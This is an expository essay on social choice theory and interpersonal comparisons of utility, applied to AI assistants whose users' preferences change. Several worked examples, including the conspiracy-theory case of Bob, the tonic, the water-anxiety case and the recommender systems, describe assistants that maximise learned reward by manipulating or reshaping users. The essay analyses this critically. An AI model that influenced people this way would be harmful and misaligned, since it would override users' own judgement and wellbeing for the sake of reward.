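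Without anonymity, the sum may give people different weights. An error in the scale of a learned reward has the same effect as a weight. If a learning method makes Sam's rewards twice as large as they should be, an assistant that adds up the learned rewards will give Sam twice the intended weight, even if its designer weighted everyone equally.

Unit comparability also requires more than knowing who has the most at stake. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers a three-person case, which we can adapt by adding a third housemate, Tom. Suppose Ruth gains more from X than Sam loses by it, and Sam loses more than Tom. This ranking doesn't determine which option has the higher sum. If Ruth gains 6, X has the higher sum when Sam and Tom lose 4 and 1, but Y does when they lose 4 and 3. Roberts proves that a rule that may use only such rankings of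 gains and losses between the two options being compared can at best give equal weight to two people and no weight to anyone else.

The usual theory avoids this by using other options to measure the differences. If Sam's gain from some third plan happens to equal Tom's loss, we can use it to put a size on that loss. With enough options, we can measure every difference in this way. As Roberts points out, this means that options which are supposed to be irrelevant help to determine the numbers, even though independence prevents them from affecting the ranking once the numbers are fixed. (John Harsanyi's theorems reach the sum by another route, from preferences between gambles.)

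### Favouring the worst off

If levels are comparable but gains and losses aren't, the best-known rule is leximin. It ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is in each, breaking ties by the second worst off, and so on. Maximin, the simpler rule used for Ruth and Sam, compares only the worst off. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed leximin, although he applied it to basic goods such as income rather than to welfare.

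d’Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin from level comparability, independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and two further conditions. One, separability, means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. The other, minimal equity, only excludes the opposite rule, which always gives priority to the best off.

The argument begins with a conflict between two people. If we swap the values in Y, Ruth gets 10 under X and 6 under Y, while Sam gets 2 and 4, so Sam is worse off than Ruth under both plans. When only levels are comparable, we can replace the four values 2, 4, 6 and 10 with any other four increasing numbers, such as 2, 4, 6 and 1,000. The rule must therefore give the same result whether Ruth loses 4 or 994 by moving from X to Y. By separability, that result also can't depend on everyone else. The rule can't call such conflicts ties, for much the same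 reason as in Arrow's theorem, so it must always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. Minimal equity rules out always favoring the better off. A 1976 theorem by Peter Hammond shows that always favoring the worse off in these two-person conflicts leads to leximin for the whole group.

Leximin picks an option that slightly benefits the worst-off person even if a thousand better-off people would each lose a great deal, as long as they would still be better off than she is. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to a dictatorship in which the dictator is a position rather than a named person. Another position could also be the dictator. For instance, Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in values don't cause large jumps in the ranking) allow a rule that depends only on how the median person fares.

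D’Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is preferable to the sum because it seems to need less information. They think that once someone has accepted comparisons between people, any saving in information is illusory and full comparability is the natural assumption.

### If both levels and units are comparable

d’Aspremont and Gevers ended their paper by asking which rules full comparability would permit besides the sum and leximin. A year later, Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that it permits hardly any, which leaves little room for compromise between the two. If there are three or more people and the rule must satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, independence, separability and minimal equity, it is either leximin or a rule that follows the sum whenever the totals differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that if continuity replaces minimal equity, only the sum is left.

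To see why compromises fail, suppose someone who cares about both the total and the distribution ranks options by the sum of the square roots of people's values. This gives extra weight to the worse off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. X scores 3.16 + 1.41 = 4.58 and Y scores 2 + 2.45 = 4.45, so X wins. Full comparability allows us to subtract 2 from everyone's values. X then scores 2.83 and Y scores 3.41, so Y wins. The ranking changes because the square root gives much more weight to gains near zero, and under full comparability the position of zero is arbitrary. Prioritarian rules need a meaningful zero, such as a life no better than no life at all.

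Roberts gives a related example. Suppose that, for two people, values of 10 and 10 are exactly as good overall as 8 and 14. Rescaling everyone's values in the same way shows that 10 and 10 must also be as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. Comparing both gains and levels therefore isn't enough to let us accept a little inequality in return for a higher total and then object more strongly as the gap grows, as many people would want to do.

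### Deciding without a common scale

The option that requires the least comparison between people is to make only Pareto improvements. If some plan Z is better than X for both Ruth and Sam, the assistant can switch from X to Z without comparing one person's gain with the other's. But neither X nor Y is a Pareto improvement on the other, so this rule can't settle the original choice between them. If the assistant kept whichever plan was already in place, the result would depend on the starting plan.

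Voting settles conflicts. Majority voting works well with two options and more than two voters, though it ignores how much each voter cares. With three options it can produce a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, but it violates independence, because the order of two options can depend on where voters rank the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options in which z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes her ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. Now x beats z by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

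This also gives her a reason to lie. She prefers x to z, so she would benefit from submitting the new ranking even if it were false. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, and at least three options could win, then either the rule has a dictator or someone will sometimes benefit from misreporting her preferences. Some researchers reply that few voters know enough about other people's preferences to exploit this.

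John Nash proposed another method in 1950, for people who can bargain. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they can't agree. The method subtracts each person's disagreement value from her value for an option, multiplies these gains together, and picks the option with the highest product. If having no meal plan is worth 0 to both Ruth and Sam, X scores 10 × 2 = 20 and Y scores 4 × 6 = 24, so they choose Y. Doubling Sam's values doesn't change the choice, because it doubles both products. Adding 10 to all his values doesn't change it either, because his disagreement value also rises by 10 and his gains stay the same.

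Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only one with four attractive properties, provided that the bargainers can also agree on gambles. It doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of anyone's scale, it treats people symmetrically, and it never selects an outcome when another available one would be better for both. Removing options that wouldn't have been chosen also doesn't change the outcome.

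The drawback is that the outcome depends on what each person can fall back on. Suppose Ruth can eat at her sister's if there is no plan, and values that at 3. Her gains fall to 7 and 1, X scores 14 and Y scores 6, so Ruth gets her way. She gets her way as soon as her fallback is worth more than 1 to her. The method may predict how bargaining would go, but it's a doubtful way to decide what is fair, since it rewards people for having good alternatives. A designer who used it for a shared assistant would also have to decide what counts as disagreement.

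*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) argues that the Borda count and Nash's method avoid comparisons between people only in a narrow sense. The Borda count doesn't compare welfare, but it compares how many options each person places between two given options. Rules that rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them compare each difference in value with that person's whole range. Giving up independence makes both kinds of comparison possible.

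Nash's method fits this pattern if we treat the disagreement point as one more option, because the ranking of X and Y then depends on a third option. If we treat it as a fixed zero, the method still satisfies independence. Baccelli notes that when all values are positive and each person has a fixed zero, there are rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a common unit, and they multiply values rather than adding them. These rules still compare people in a way. When the disagreement values are 0, moving from X to Y cuts Ruth's value by 60% and triples Sam's, and the tripling counts as the larger change when the values are multiplied. Someone who rejects comparisons of welfare may still want to know why a proportional change for Ruth should count the same as an equal one for Sam.

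Roberts is more sympathetic to the Borda count, which he describes as what a utilitarian might do with only rankings. If we have no idea whether one person's step from second place to first is bigger than another's, we may as well count every step as 1. On this view, the Borda count is a rough estimate of the sum of utilities and will sometimes be wrong.

### Partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, proposed that people's welfare can be partially comparable. He observed that earlier writers had considered only the two extremes, full comparability and none. In his well-known example, we don't need an exact scale to accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

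Roberts formalizes the idea by considering every set of values consistent with what we know, instead of just one. One option ranks above another only if it has the higher sum in every set. Suppose one unit on Nero's scale might be worth anything from a hundredth of a unit to a hundred units on another Roman's scale. If Nero gained 1,000 on his scale from the fire and a million Romans each lost 1 on theirs, his gain was worth at most 100,000 of their units, while they lost a million. So the fire was bad overall, even with this much uncertainty about how the scales compare.

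Plan X gives Ruth 6 units more than plan Y does, and Y gives Sam 4 more than X does. X has the higher sum if one of Sam's units is worth less than 1.5 of Ruth's. If we are confident that neither person's unit is worth more than 1.25 of the other's, X ranks above Y. If the ratio could be as high as 2, the plans are unranked. Narrowing the range of possible ratios lets us rank more pairs of plans without reversing any existing ranking. A ratio of exactly 1 gives the ordinary sum, and with no limits on the ratio we can rank only Pareto improvements.

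Limited evidence about learned rewards can therefore be useful. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the sum favoured A unless Ana's choices followed her values more than about 5.4 times as closely as Ben's followed his. A designer who could show that people differ in this respect by at most a factor of five could rank A first without knowing either person's true scale. If sixfold differences are possible, as they were in the experiment with rotated bars, the designer cannot rank the options.

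An assistant must still act when two options are unranked. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible scales and picking the option with the highest expected sum, or ranking two options only when one very probably has the higher sum. He says these ideas need more work, and the expected sum has a particular difficulty.

Suppose Ruth prefers X by 6 of her units, Sam prefers Y by 4 of his, and one of Sam's units is equally likely to be worth 4 of Ruth's or a quarter of one. On average, one of Sam's units is worth 2.125 of Ruth's, so his 4 are worth 8.5 of hers, which favours Y. But if we calculate in Sam's units, one of Ruth's is worth 2.125 of his on average, so her 6 are worth 12.75 of his, which favours X. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so they don't determine which unit to use. Someone has to choose a unit before a designer can average over the possible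 scales.

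## Which goals for an AI serving a changing person depend on comparing selves?

Ruth and Sam both exist whatever their assistant does, so a rule for combining their values always applies to the same two people. But Alice's assistant can soothe her worries, so it partly decides which of her selves will be there to judge the dinner. Comparing selves may therefore matter both for settling conflicts between them and for deciding which of them the assistant should bring about. Some goals for an assistant need both kinds of comparison, some need only the first, and some need neither but have other drawbacks.

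### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a dynamic reward MDP. The objectives differ mainly in whose evaluation counts for each step. In the formulas below, R(θ, t) means R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the reward that the self in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The horizon H is the number of steps, which are numbered from 0 to H − 1. The person is in state θ_t at step t and ends in state θ_H. The sums run over all steps, and the assistant maximises their expected value. "Inaction" means the assistant does nothing at every step.

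| Objective | What the assistant aims at |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ p(θ, t)·R(θ, t), where p(θ, t) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t under inaction |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop as they would under inaction |
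| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t), for one step at a time |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), where the designer chooses θ* |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every self rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without making it worse for another |

The "UD" in the last name stands for "unambiguous desirability," which is the requirement that no self prefers inaction.

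Each objective has some appeal. With real-time reward, the self who lives through each moment judges it, while final reward relies on hindsight. Initial reward is supposed to give the assistant no reason to change what the person wants. Natural-shifts reward lets people's evaluations develop as they would have anyway.

Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems already resemble the first two goals. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers can resemble final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. Both matches depend on several simplifying assumptions.

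### Changing one self's scale

Carroll and colleagues don't apply the invariance test from social choice theory to their objectives, but the results follow from the formulas. We multiply one self's rewards by a positive number, or add a constant to each of them, leave the other selves' rewards alone, and check whether the best policy can change. The table assumes a known starting self and a fixed number of steps.

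| Objective | Multiplying one self's rewards | Adding a constant to one self's rewards | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | No change | No change | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | No change | No change | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | No change | No change | Nothing |
| ParetoUD | No change | No change | Nothing |
| Natural-shifts reward | Can change the policy | No change | Units |
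| Constrained real-time reward | Can change the policy | No change | Units |
| Real-time reward | Can change the policy | Can change the policy | Units and levels |
| Final reward | Can change the policy | Can change the policy | Units and levels |

Under initial and privileged reward, a single self scores everything, so the scale of that self's scores makes no difference. Myopic reward uses several selves but never adds scores from different selves. ParetoUD compares each self's total for a policy with that self's total for inaction.

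To see why two of the objectives need only units, suppose the assistant shops once, on Monday, for Monday's and Tuesday's dinners. Alice is worried on Monday, and her worry will pass overnight whatever the assistant buys. Worried Alice gives 8 to a healthy dinner and −8 to a burger, and later Alice gives them −5 and 5. Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both score Monday's dinner with worried Alice's numbers and Tuesday's with later Alice's. Two healthy dinners score 8 − 5 = 3 and two burgers score −3, so the assistant buys healthy food. Doubling later Alice's numbers would reverse the choice, as it did when the assistant added the two evaluations. Adding 100 to both of her numbers would make the totals 103 and 97, so the assistant would still buy healthy food.

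The constant makes no difference because later Alice is there on Tuesday in either case. Real-time reward would also need only units here, since the assistant can't affect Alice's state of mind. If it could, making her stop worrying sooner would let it collect the extra 100 more often. Under final reward, it could collect the constant for every step at once by ensuring that the self with the higher numbers was there at the end.

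If the number of steps can vary, real-time reward also needs a meaningful zero point. For example, if an assistant can persuade someone to stay online longer, adding the same positive constant to every self's rewards makes long sessions score higher relative to short ones.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper is about Bob, who starts with no liking for conspiracy theories. At each step, the assistant can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. Otherwise, he is in his natural state.

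| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants to never see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants to always see it.

Under real-time reward, inaction earns 10 per step. Constant influence earns −100 at the first step, when natural Bob does the scoring, and 100 at each later step. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20. Over three steps, influence totals 100 and inaction totals 30, so for horizons of three or more steps the assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

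The next table changes influenced Bob's scale and leaves natural Bob's alone. These variations are not in the paper, but they use its formula.

| Change to influenced Bob's rewards | His rewards for inaction and influence | Shortest horizon at which influence is best |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100, 100 | 3 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | −50, 50 | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.2 | −20, 20 | 13 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | −10, 10 | Never |
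| Subtract 90 | −190, 10 | Never |

Influenced Bob would make the same choices between gambles in every row. Only his reward for influence affects the result, because an assistant that has begun to influence him never stops. Subtracting 50 would therefore have the same effect as halving. Any multiplier above 1.2 makes influence the best policy even over two steps.

The usual methods could produce a tenfold error in the scale because they treat consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences. Converts to a conspiracy theory may well be very sure of themselves. If influenced Bob's choices followed his values ten times as closely as natural Bob's did, his fitted rewards would be ten times too large relative to natural Bob's. The assistant might then convert Bob because conversion makes him more decisive, even though his real values give it no reason to.

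Maximizing final reward leads the AI to influence Bob even over a single step, because the step is judged by the reward function Bob has after it. Influence scores 100 and inaction scores 10. Multiplying influenced Bob's rewards by less than 0.1, or subtracting more than 90 from each, would make inaction score higher over any horizon.

If Bob starts in his natural state, the assistant leaves him alone under initial, natural-shifts, constrained real-time and myopic reward, and under ParetoUD. Natural-shifts reward needs no comparison in this case, since Bob would stay natural under inaction. Privileged reward gives the same result if the designer privileges natural Bob. (Most people will feel that natural Bob should win, but Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a tired woman and her AI personal trainer, where influence is harder to condemn.)

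### When every self prefers inaction

In Bob's case, at least one self wanted the influence. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which neither self wants it, but real-time reward still favours it. Their example has no story, so suppose that an assistant can give a gloomy woman a bitter tonic. She is cheerful at the next step if she gets it and gloomy if she doesn't. Her gloomy self assigns a reward of 5 to a step without the tonic and 0 to a step with it. Her cheerful self assigns 25 and 20, respectively.

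Both selves rate every step 5 higher without the tonic, so both would want the assistant never to serve it. But over ten steps, never serving it earns 50, while serving it at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Even more oddly, under final reward the assistant does nothing for nine steps and serves the tonic at the tenth, so that the cheerful self, who gives higher numbers, scores the whole period.

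The two reward functions differ only by a constant of 20. If we subtract 20 from the cheerful self's numbers, the functions are identical and nobody would serve the tonic. Under real-time reward, subtracting more than 15 removes the incentive to serve it, whatever the horizon. So someone who accepts comparisons of units but not of levels cannot tell these two selves apart. For them, real-time reward goes against both selves because of a number they consider meaningless.

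Pairwise comparisons won't supply that number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an engine has low or high mileage and its owner can keep or replace it. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. The survey applies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. At each mileage, the trained model's implied rewards have exactly the right difference between keeping and replacing. But the implied reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so the order is reversed. If the two mileages were instead a person's two moods, an assistant whose goal was real-time reward would bring about the wrong mood.

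Whether real-time reward is a sensible goal in the tonic story depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure how each moment feels, the selves' "preference" for no tonic is only a dislike of the taste, which seems worth putting up with in order to be cheerful. An assistant that cares about how her life feels then has reason to maximize real-time reward, though it would need evidence that a cheerful step feels 20 better than a gloomy one. But if the numbers measure what each self wants the assistant to do, all things considered, the gloomy self doesn't want the tonic even though she knows it would cheer her up.

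Carroll and colleagues favour the second reading. They ask whether an assistant should move people into states with higher rewards, and conclude that it should respect a person's own judgement when all her selves agree. Each self's evaluation should already include any comparison between being gloomy and being cheerful. This seems right when the person can foresee how she will change. But in their model, reward functions can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, so a wish to become a different sort of person shows up only through the actions that would bring about that change.

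### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It covers cases with two selves, finitely many situations and no chance events. The person starts as the first self and becomes the second only if the assistant takes a particular influence action, and there is no way back. Let A be the highest long-run average reward per step that the assistant can get without ever influencing the person, as scored by the first self. Let B be the long-run average that some policy gets after the influence, as scored by the second self. The theorem says that if

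B − A > ε

for some positive ε, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that keeps growing. Reaching the point of influence takes a limited number of steps and can lose only a limited amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy averages at least ε more reward per step than any policy that leaves the person alone. These averages exist because there are finitely many situations and nothing happens by chance, so a fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle of situations.

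The condition subtracts a number on the first self's scale from a number on the second self's. We can make it false by subtracting B − A or more from all of the second self's rewards, or true for any two selves by adding a large enough constant to them. Without comparable levels, we can't use the theorem to tell which cases are dangerous.

Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because inaction returns him to his natural state, but the arithmetic is similar. His averages are 100 under constant influence and 10 under inaction, and the gap of 90 is the amount we had to subtract to remove the incentive. For the tonic, the averages are 20 and 5, so the gap is 15.

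How short the horizon must be to avoid the problem depends on the scale of the learned rewards. With Bob's current numbers, inaction is best only up to a horizon of two steps. If influenced Bob's learned rewards were a fifth as large, inaction would still be best at eleven steps. Short horizons also create other problems. A user may enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in the recommendations, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

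### The defence of real-time reward

A defender of real-time reward may answer that if Bob's numbers are right, the assistant should influence him. Natural Bob suffers one step worth −100, and influenced Bob then enjoys steps worth 100 each instead of 10. On this view, people who object to the result don't really believe the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this conclusion follows from the numbers only if value adds up over time and the two Bobs' rewards are comparable. Philosophers and economists have challenged both assumptions. The philosopher James Griffin, for instance, criticised what he called the "totting-up model," on which a person's well-being over a period is the sum of her well-being at each moment. Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether the rewards are comparable. They add that even someone who accepts comparability needs to trust the learned rewards enough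 to compare them across steps, and each self might exaggerate to get its way.

They are less concerned about addition, and their own objectives all rely on sums. They note that adding rewards need not be restrictive, because if the description of each situation includes everything that has happened so far, we can set every reward except the last to zero and use the last to evaluate the whole course of events.

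That works when one self does all the scoring, but under real-time reward, moving a reward to a different step can change which self scores it. Suppose we add up each Bob's rewards for a whole course of events and assign the total to the last step. Neither Bob's ranking of whole courses changes, but real-time reward now counts only the scores of the Bob present at the last step. Over two steps, constant influence scores 200, because influenced Bob does the scoring, while inaction scores 20. Influence is now best from a horizon of two steps instead of three.

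Besides a common unit and a common zero, real-time reward needs a correct way to divide each self's reward between steps. We can't infer that division even from choices between gambles over whole courses of events. Myopic, natural-shifts and constrained real-time reward need it too. Initial, final and privileged reward and ParetoUD don't, because they have one self at a time score the whole course.

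### What it costs to avoid comparison

The four objectives that need no comparison between selves avoid it in ways Arrow's theorem would lead us to expect. Initial and privileged reward make one self a dictator. Myopic reward has a series of dictators, each for a single step. ParetoUD has no dictator but leaves many conflicts unsettled.

Economists have a similar difficulty measuring the welfare of people whose plans are inconsistent over time. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses the two usual measures. The Pareto criterion ranks one plan above another only if no self objects, so it leaves many plans unranked. "Long-run utility," which gives no special weight to the present moment, ranks them all but can contradict a preference that every self shares. Real-time reward has the same fault in the tonic example.

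Carroll and colleagues call the main danger of initial reward "reward lock-in." If the developers learn Bob's reward function when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his natural state and wants to be left alone, it will convert him again. Relearning his reward function from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories if he is still a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot could similarly harm a patient who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought.

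Early answers may also be poorly thought out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper about people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests that an AI should sometimes follow a person's later decisions because they reflect better-formed preferences. In other cases the AI would be right to ignore a change. A system that maximises initial reward can't make this distinction because it ignores all later changes.

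Maximising a person's initial reward can even lead an assistant to turn them into someone who dislikes the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and gives it a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the ambitious Derek would have approved.

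The later Derek would himself prefer to stop, so we can see that something has gone wrong for him without comparing selves. Judging whether his unhappiness outweighs the ambition does require a common scale. With the example's numbers, real-time reward leads the assistant to leave Derek alone, while natural-shifts and myopic reward lead it to make him a poet. Real-time reward therefore does well with Derek, though it does badly with Bob.

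A system may also appear myopic when it isn't. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose one video at a time, picking whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If the developers keep retraining such a system on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it approaches the policy that long-horizon training would produce. The predicted total for a session may include minutes watched by a curious user and by the hooked user he becomes, so the goal again depends on comparing selves.

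ParetoUD avoids harming any self, judged by that self's own standards and relative to inaction, but it often permits very little. Any influence on Bob is worse for his natural self, so only inaction qualifies, and the same is true for Derek. Every self that the assistant could bring about has a veto. Suppose Bob's assistant could teach him to check sources. Natural Bob might be glad of the lessons, but if influenced Bob would object, his objection would block them even if he never came into existence.

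ParetoUD sometimes permits more. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But the two future selves each prefer their own career, and ParetoUD provides no way to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory might divide the gains fairly between selves, but many such rules would require the comparisons that ParetoUD was designed to avoid.

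Agreement between selves also doesn't guarantee that the assistant's methods are acceptable. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three so that he drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because all his selves prefer the result to inaction. Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether it is desirable.

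The objective also depends on what counts as inaction. For a social media feed, inaction might mean showing posts in order of date, showing them at random, or having no feed at all. A policy that every self prefers to one of these baselines may leave some self worse off than another baseline would. The designer therefore has to choose a baseline even when they avoid choosing a scale for comparing selves, just as Nash's bargaining method requires a disagreement point.

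Another compromise is to minimise the worst regret. A policy's regret for each self is how far its total reward falls short of the total from that self's favourite policy, with both totals measured by that self's reward function. Natural Bob's regret is 110 for each step with influence, and influenced Bob's is 200 for each step without it. If the assistant must either always or never influence Bob, always influencing him minimises the larger regret. Halving influenced Bob's rewards reduces his regret to 100 per step, which makes never influencing the better choice. Adding a constant to his rewards would not change his regret, so this rule requires the two selves' rewards to have comparable units but not comparable levels.

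Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Making selves comparable wouldn't necessarily change this. In preliminary work, they applied standard social choice rules across selves, including the sum and priority for the worst off, and did not find that these reliably led to better influence.

Designers could instead limit how an assistant may change people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should govern how preferences develop as people use AI systems, since there is no fixed set of preferences to satisfy. They want changes to be coherent, grounded in good information, protected against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. A ban on deception needs no common scale, and it would rule out converting Bob with material the assistant knows is false. Endorsement on reflection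 is harder to apply, because influenced Bob may reflect at length and endorse everything that happened to him.

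## Are there facts that make different people's values comparable?

Suppose someone says that the choice between A and B matters more to Ana than to Ben. Ana's and Ben's choices alone are consistent with both this claim and its opposite, so if the claim is true, something else must make it true. Philosophers and economists have proposed several candidates: what the two people feel, which of their lives anyone would rather live, what goods they stand to gain, and how an interpreter would best make sense of them. Sceptics reply that the claim rests on a value judgement, or that there is no fact for it to describe.

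### Robbins and the privacy of minds

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known sceptical argument in 1932. Ana and Ben can each tell by introspection how satisfied they are, but neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes this along with an older remark by the economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another. Nobody would ever find out if the ratio were the same in every respect, Jevons thought, because each person weighs a motive only against their own other motives.

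Robbins thought that people who compare satisfactions rely on a value judgement, for example that we should treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction. He didn't think they should stop making these comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he wanted to show that their disagreement had few practical implications. His own politics were provisionally utilitarian. A Mises Wire article from a tradition that would ban such comparisons from welfare economics concedes that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless.

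Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951 and wrote that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning." List distinguishes underdetermined claims from indeterminate ones. A claim is underdetermined if all the evidence is compatible with both it and a rival claim. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which of them is right. For example, nobody can now find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he crossed the Rubicon, but there is still a fact about how many he had. Robbins's argument, if it works, shows that comparisons of satisfaction are underdetermined. Arrow's conclusion that they are indeterminate requires the further premise that there are no facts beyond the reach of evidence, which many people would reject.

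For Robbins, then, the claim about Ana and Ben may be true because her satisfaction really is larger, but that fact would not appear in anyone's choices. For a sceptic of the stronger kind, no such fact exists. (Privacy alone can't be the whole problem. Nobody directly observes that Ben feels anything at all, and few economists doubt that he does.)

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi took two routes from preferences to a sum of people's values. One is his aggregation theorem of 1955, which concerns gambles with known probabilities and makes three assumptions:

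- Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- A ranking that someone makes on everyone's behalf, such as a designer's, also meets them.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the designer's ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that the designer ranks gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

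possibly with a constant added. Here U₁ is the first person's value for an outcome, on the scale we get from her choices between gambles, and a₁ is her weight. If the designer also ranks an option higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

Ruth and Sam's meal plans show why this works. Ruth values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 4, while Sam values them at 2 and 6. A coin toss between the plans is worth 7 to Ruth and 4 to Sam on average. Suppose a third plan is also worth 7 to Ruth and 4 to Sam. Both are indifferent between that plan and the toss, so the designer must be too. The designer's value for the third plan is therefore halfway between her values for X and Y. The same reasoning applies to mixtures of plans in any proportion, so the designer's value must rise linearly with each person's, which makes it a weighted sum of theirs.

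The weights alone don't compare people, because they depend on the scale used for each person's values. Suppose the designer is indifferent between X and Y, and X gives Ruth 6 more than Y does but gives Sam 4 less. Sam's weight must then be 1.5 times Ruth's. If we double all of Sam's values, which describes his preferences equally well, he loses 8 and his weight drops to 0.75 times Ruth's, although nothing about Sam or the designer has changed.

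Choosing a scale for each person wouldn't be enough either. A high weight for Sam could mean that the designer thinks his numbers understate how strongly he feels things, or that she is fond of him. Another designer who gives Ruth and Sam equal weights, and so prefers X, meets Harsanyi's assumptions just as well. The theorem shows what form a designer's trade-offs must take but doesn't determine which trade-offs are correct. We could learn the weights from the designer's choices, but not from Ruth's and Sam's own choices.

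Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the separate objection that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of well-being. The numbers U represent a person's preferences between gambles, and those preferences may reflect caution as well as how good each outcome is. Suppose we knew how well off Ruth and Sam would be on a common scale, and that each of them prefers the gamble with the highest average square root of well-being.

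| | Ruth | Sam | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being under plan P | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Well-being under plan Q | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Value from gambles, plan P | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Value from gambles, plan Q | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Total well-being is higher under P, but a designer who adds up the values from gambles picks Q. Her ranking is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, although a utilitarian who cares about total well-being would prefer P.

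Defenders of Harsanyi answer that choices between gambles do measure differences in well-being, an assumption called Bernoulli's hypothesis. One defence is that words like "well-being" had no settled quantitative meaning before decision theory, so we are free to use choices between gambles to give them one. On that view, the first two rows of the table describe nothing real. This reply is reasonable, but it concerns only the relative sizes of differences within one person's life, so it doesn't relate Ruth's unit to Sam's.

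### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's other route uses preferences about being different people. Ruth can compare X with Y for herself, but she can also compare being Ruth under X, with Ruth's tastes, to being Sam under Y, with Sam's tastes. Economists call these extended preferences. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to compare levels of well-being directly. If those preferences also covered gambles, we could compare units of well-being too. For example, suppose Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, and we ask people which option they would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben. If everyone would choose A, then the choice matters more to Ana than to Ben.

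Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, examine extended preferences as a way to rescue the theory that a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Each person's ordinary preferences form a separate ranking, so the theory offers no obvious way to compare how well off different people are, and extended preferences would join these rankings.

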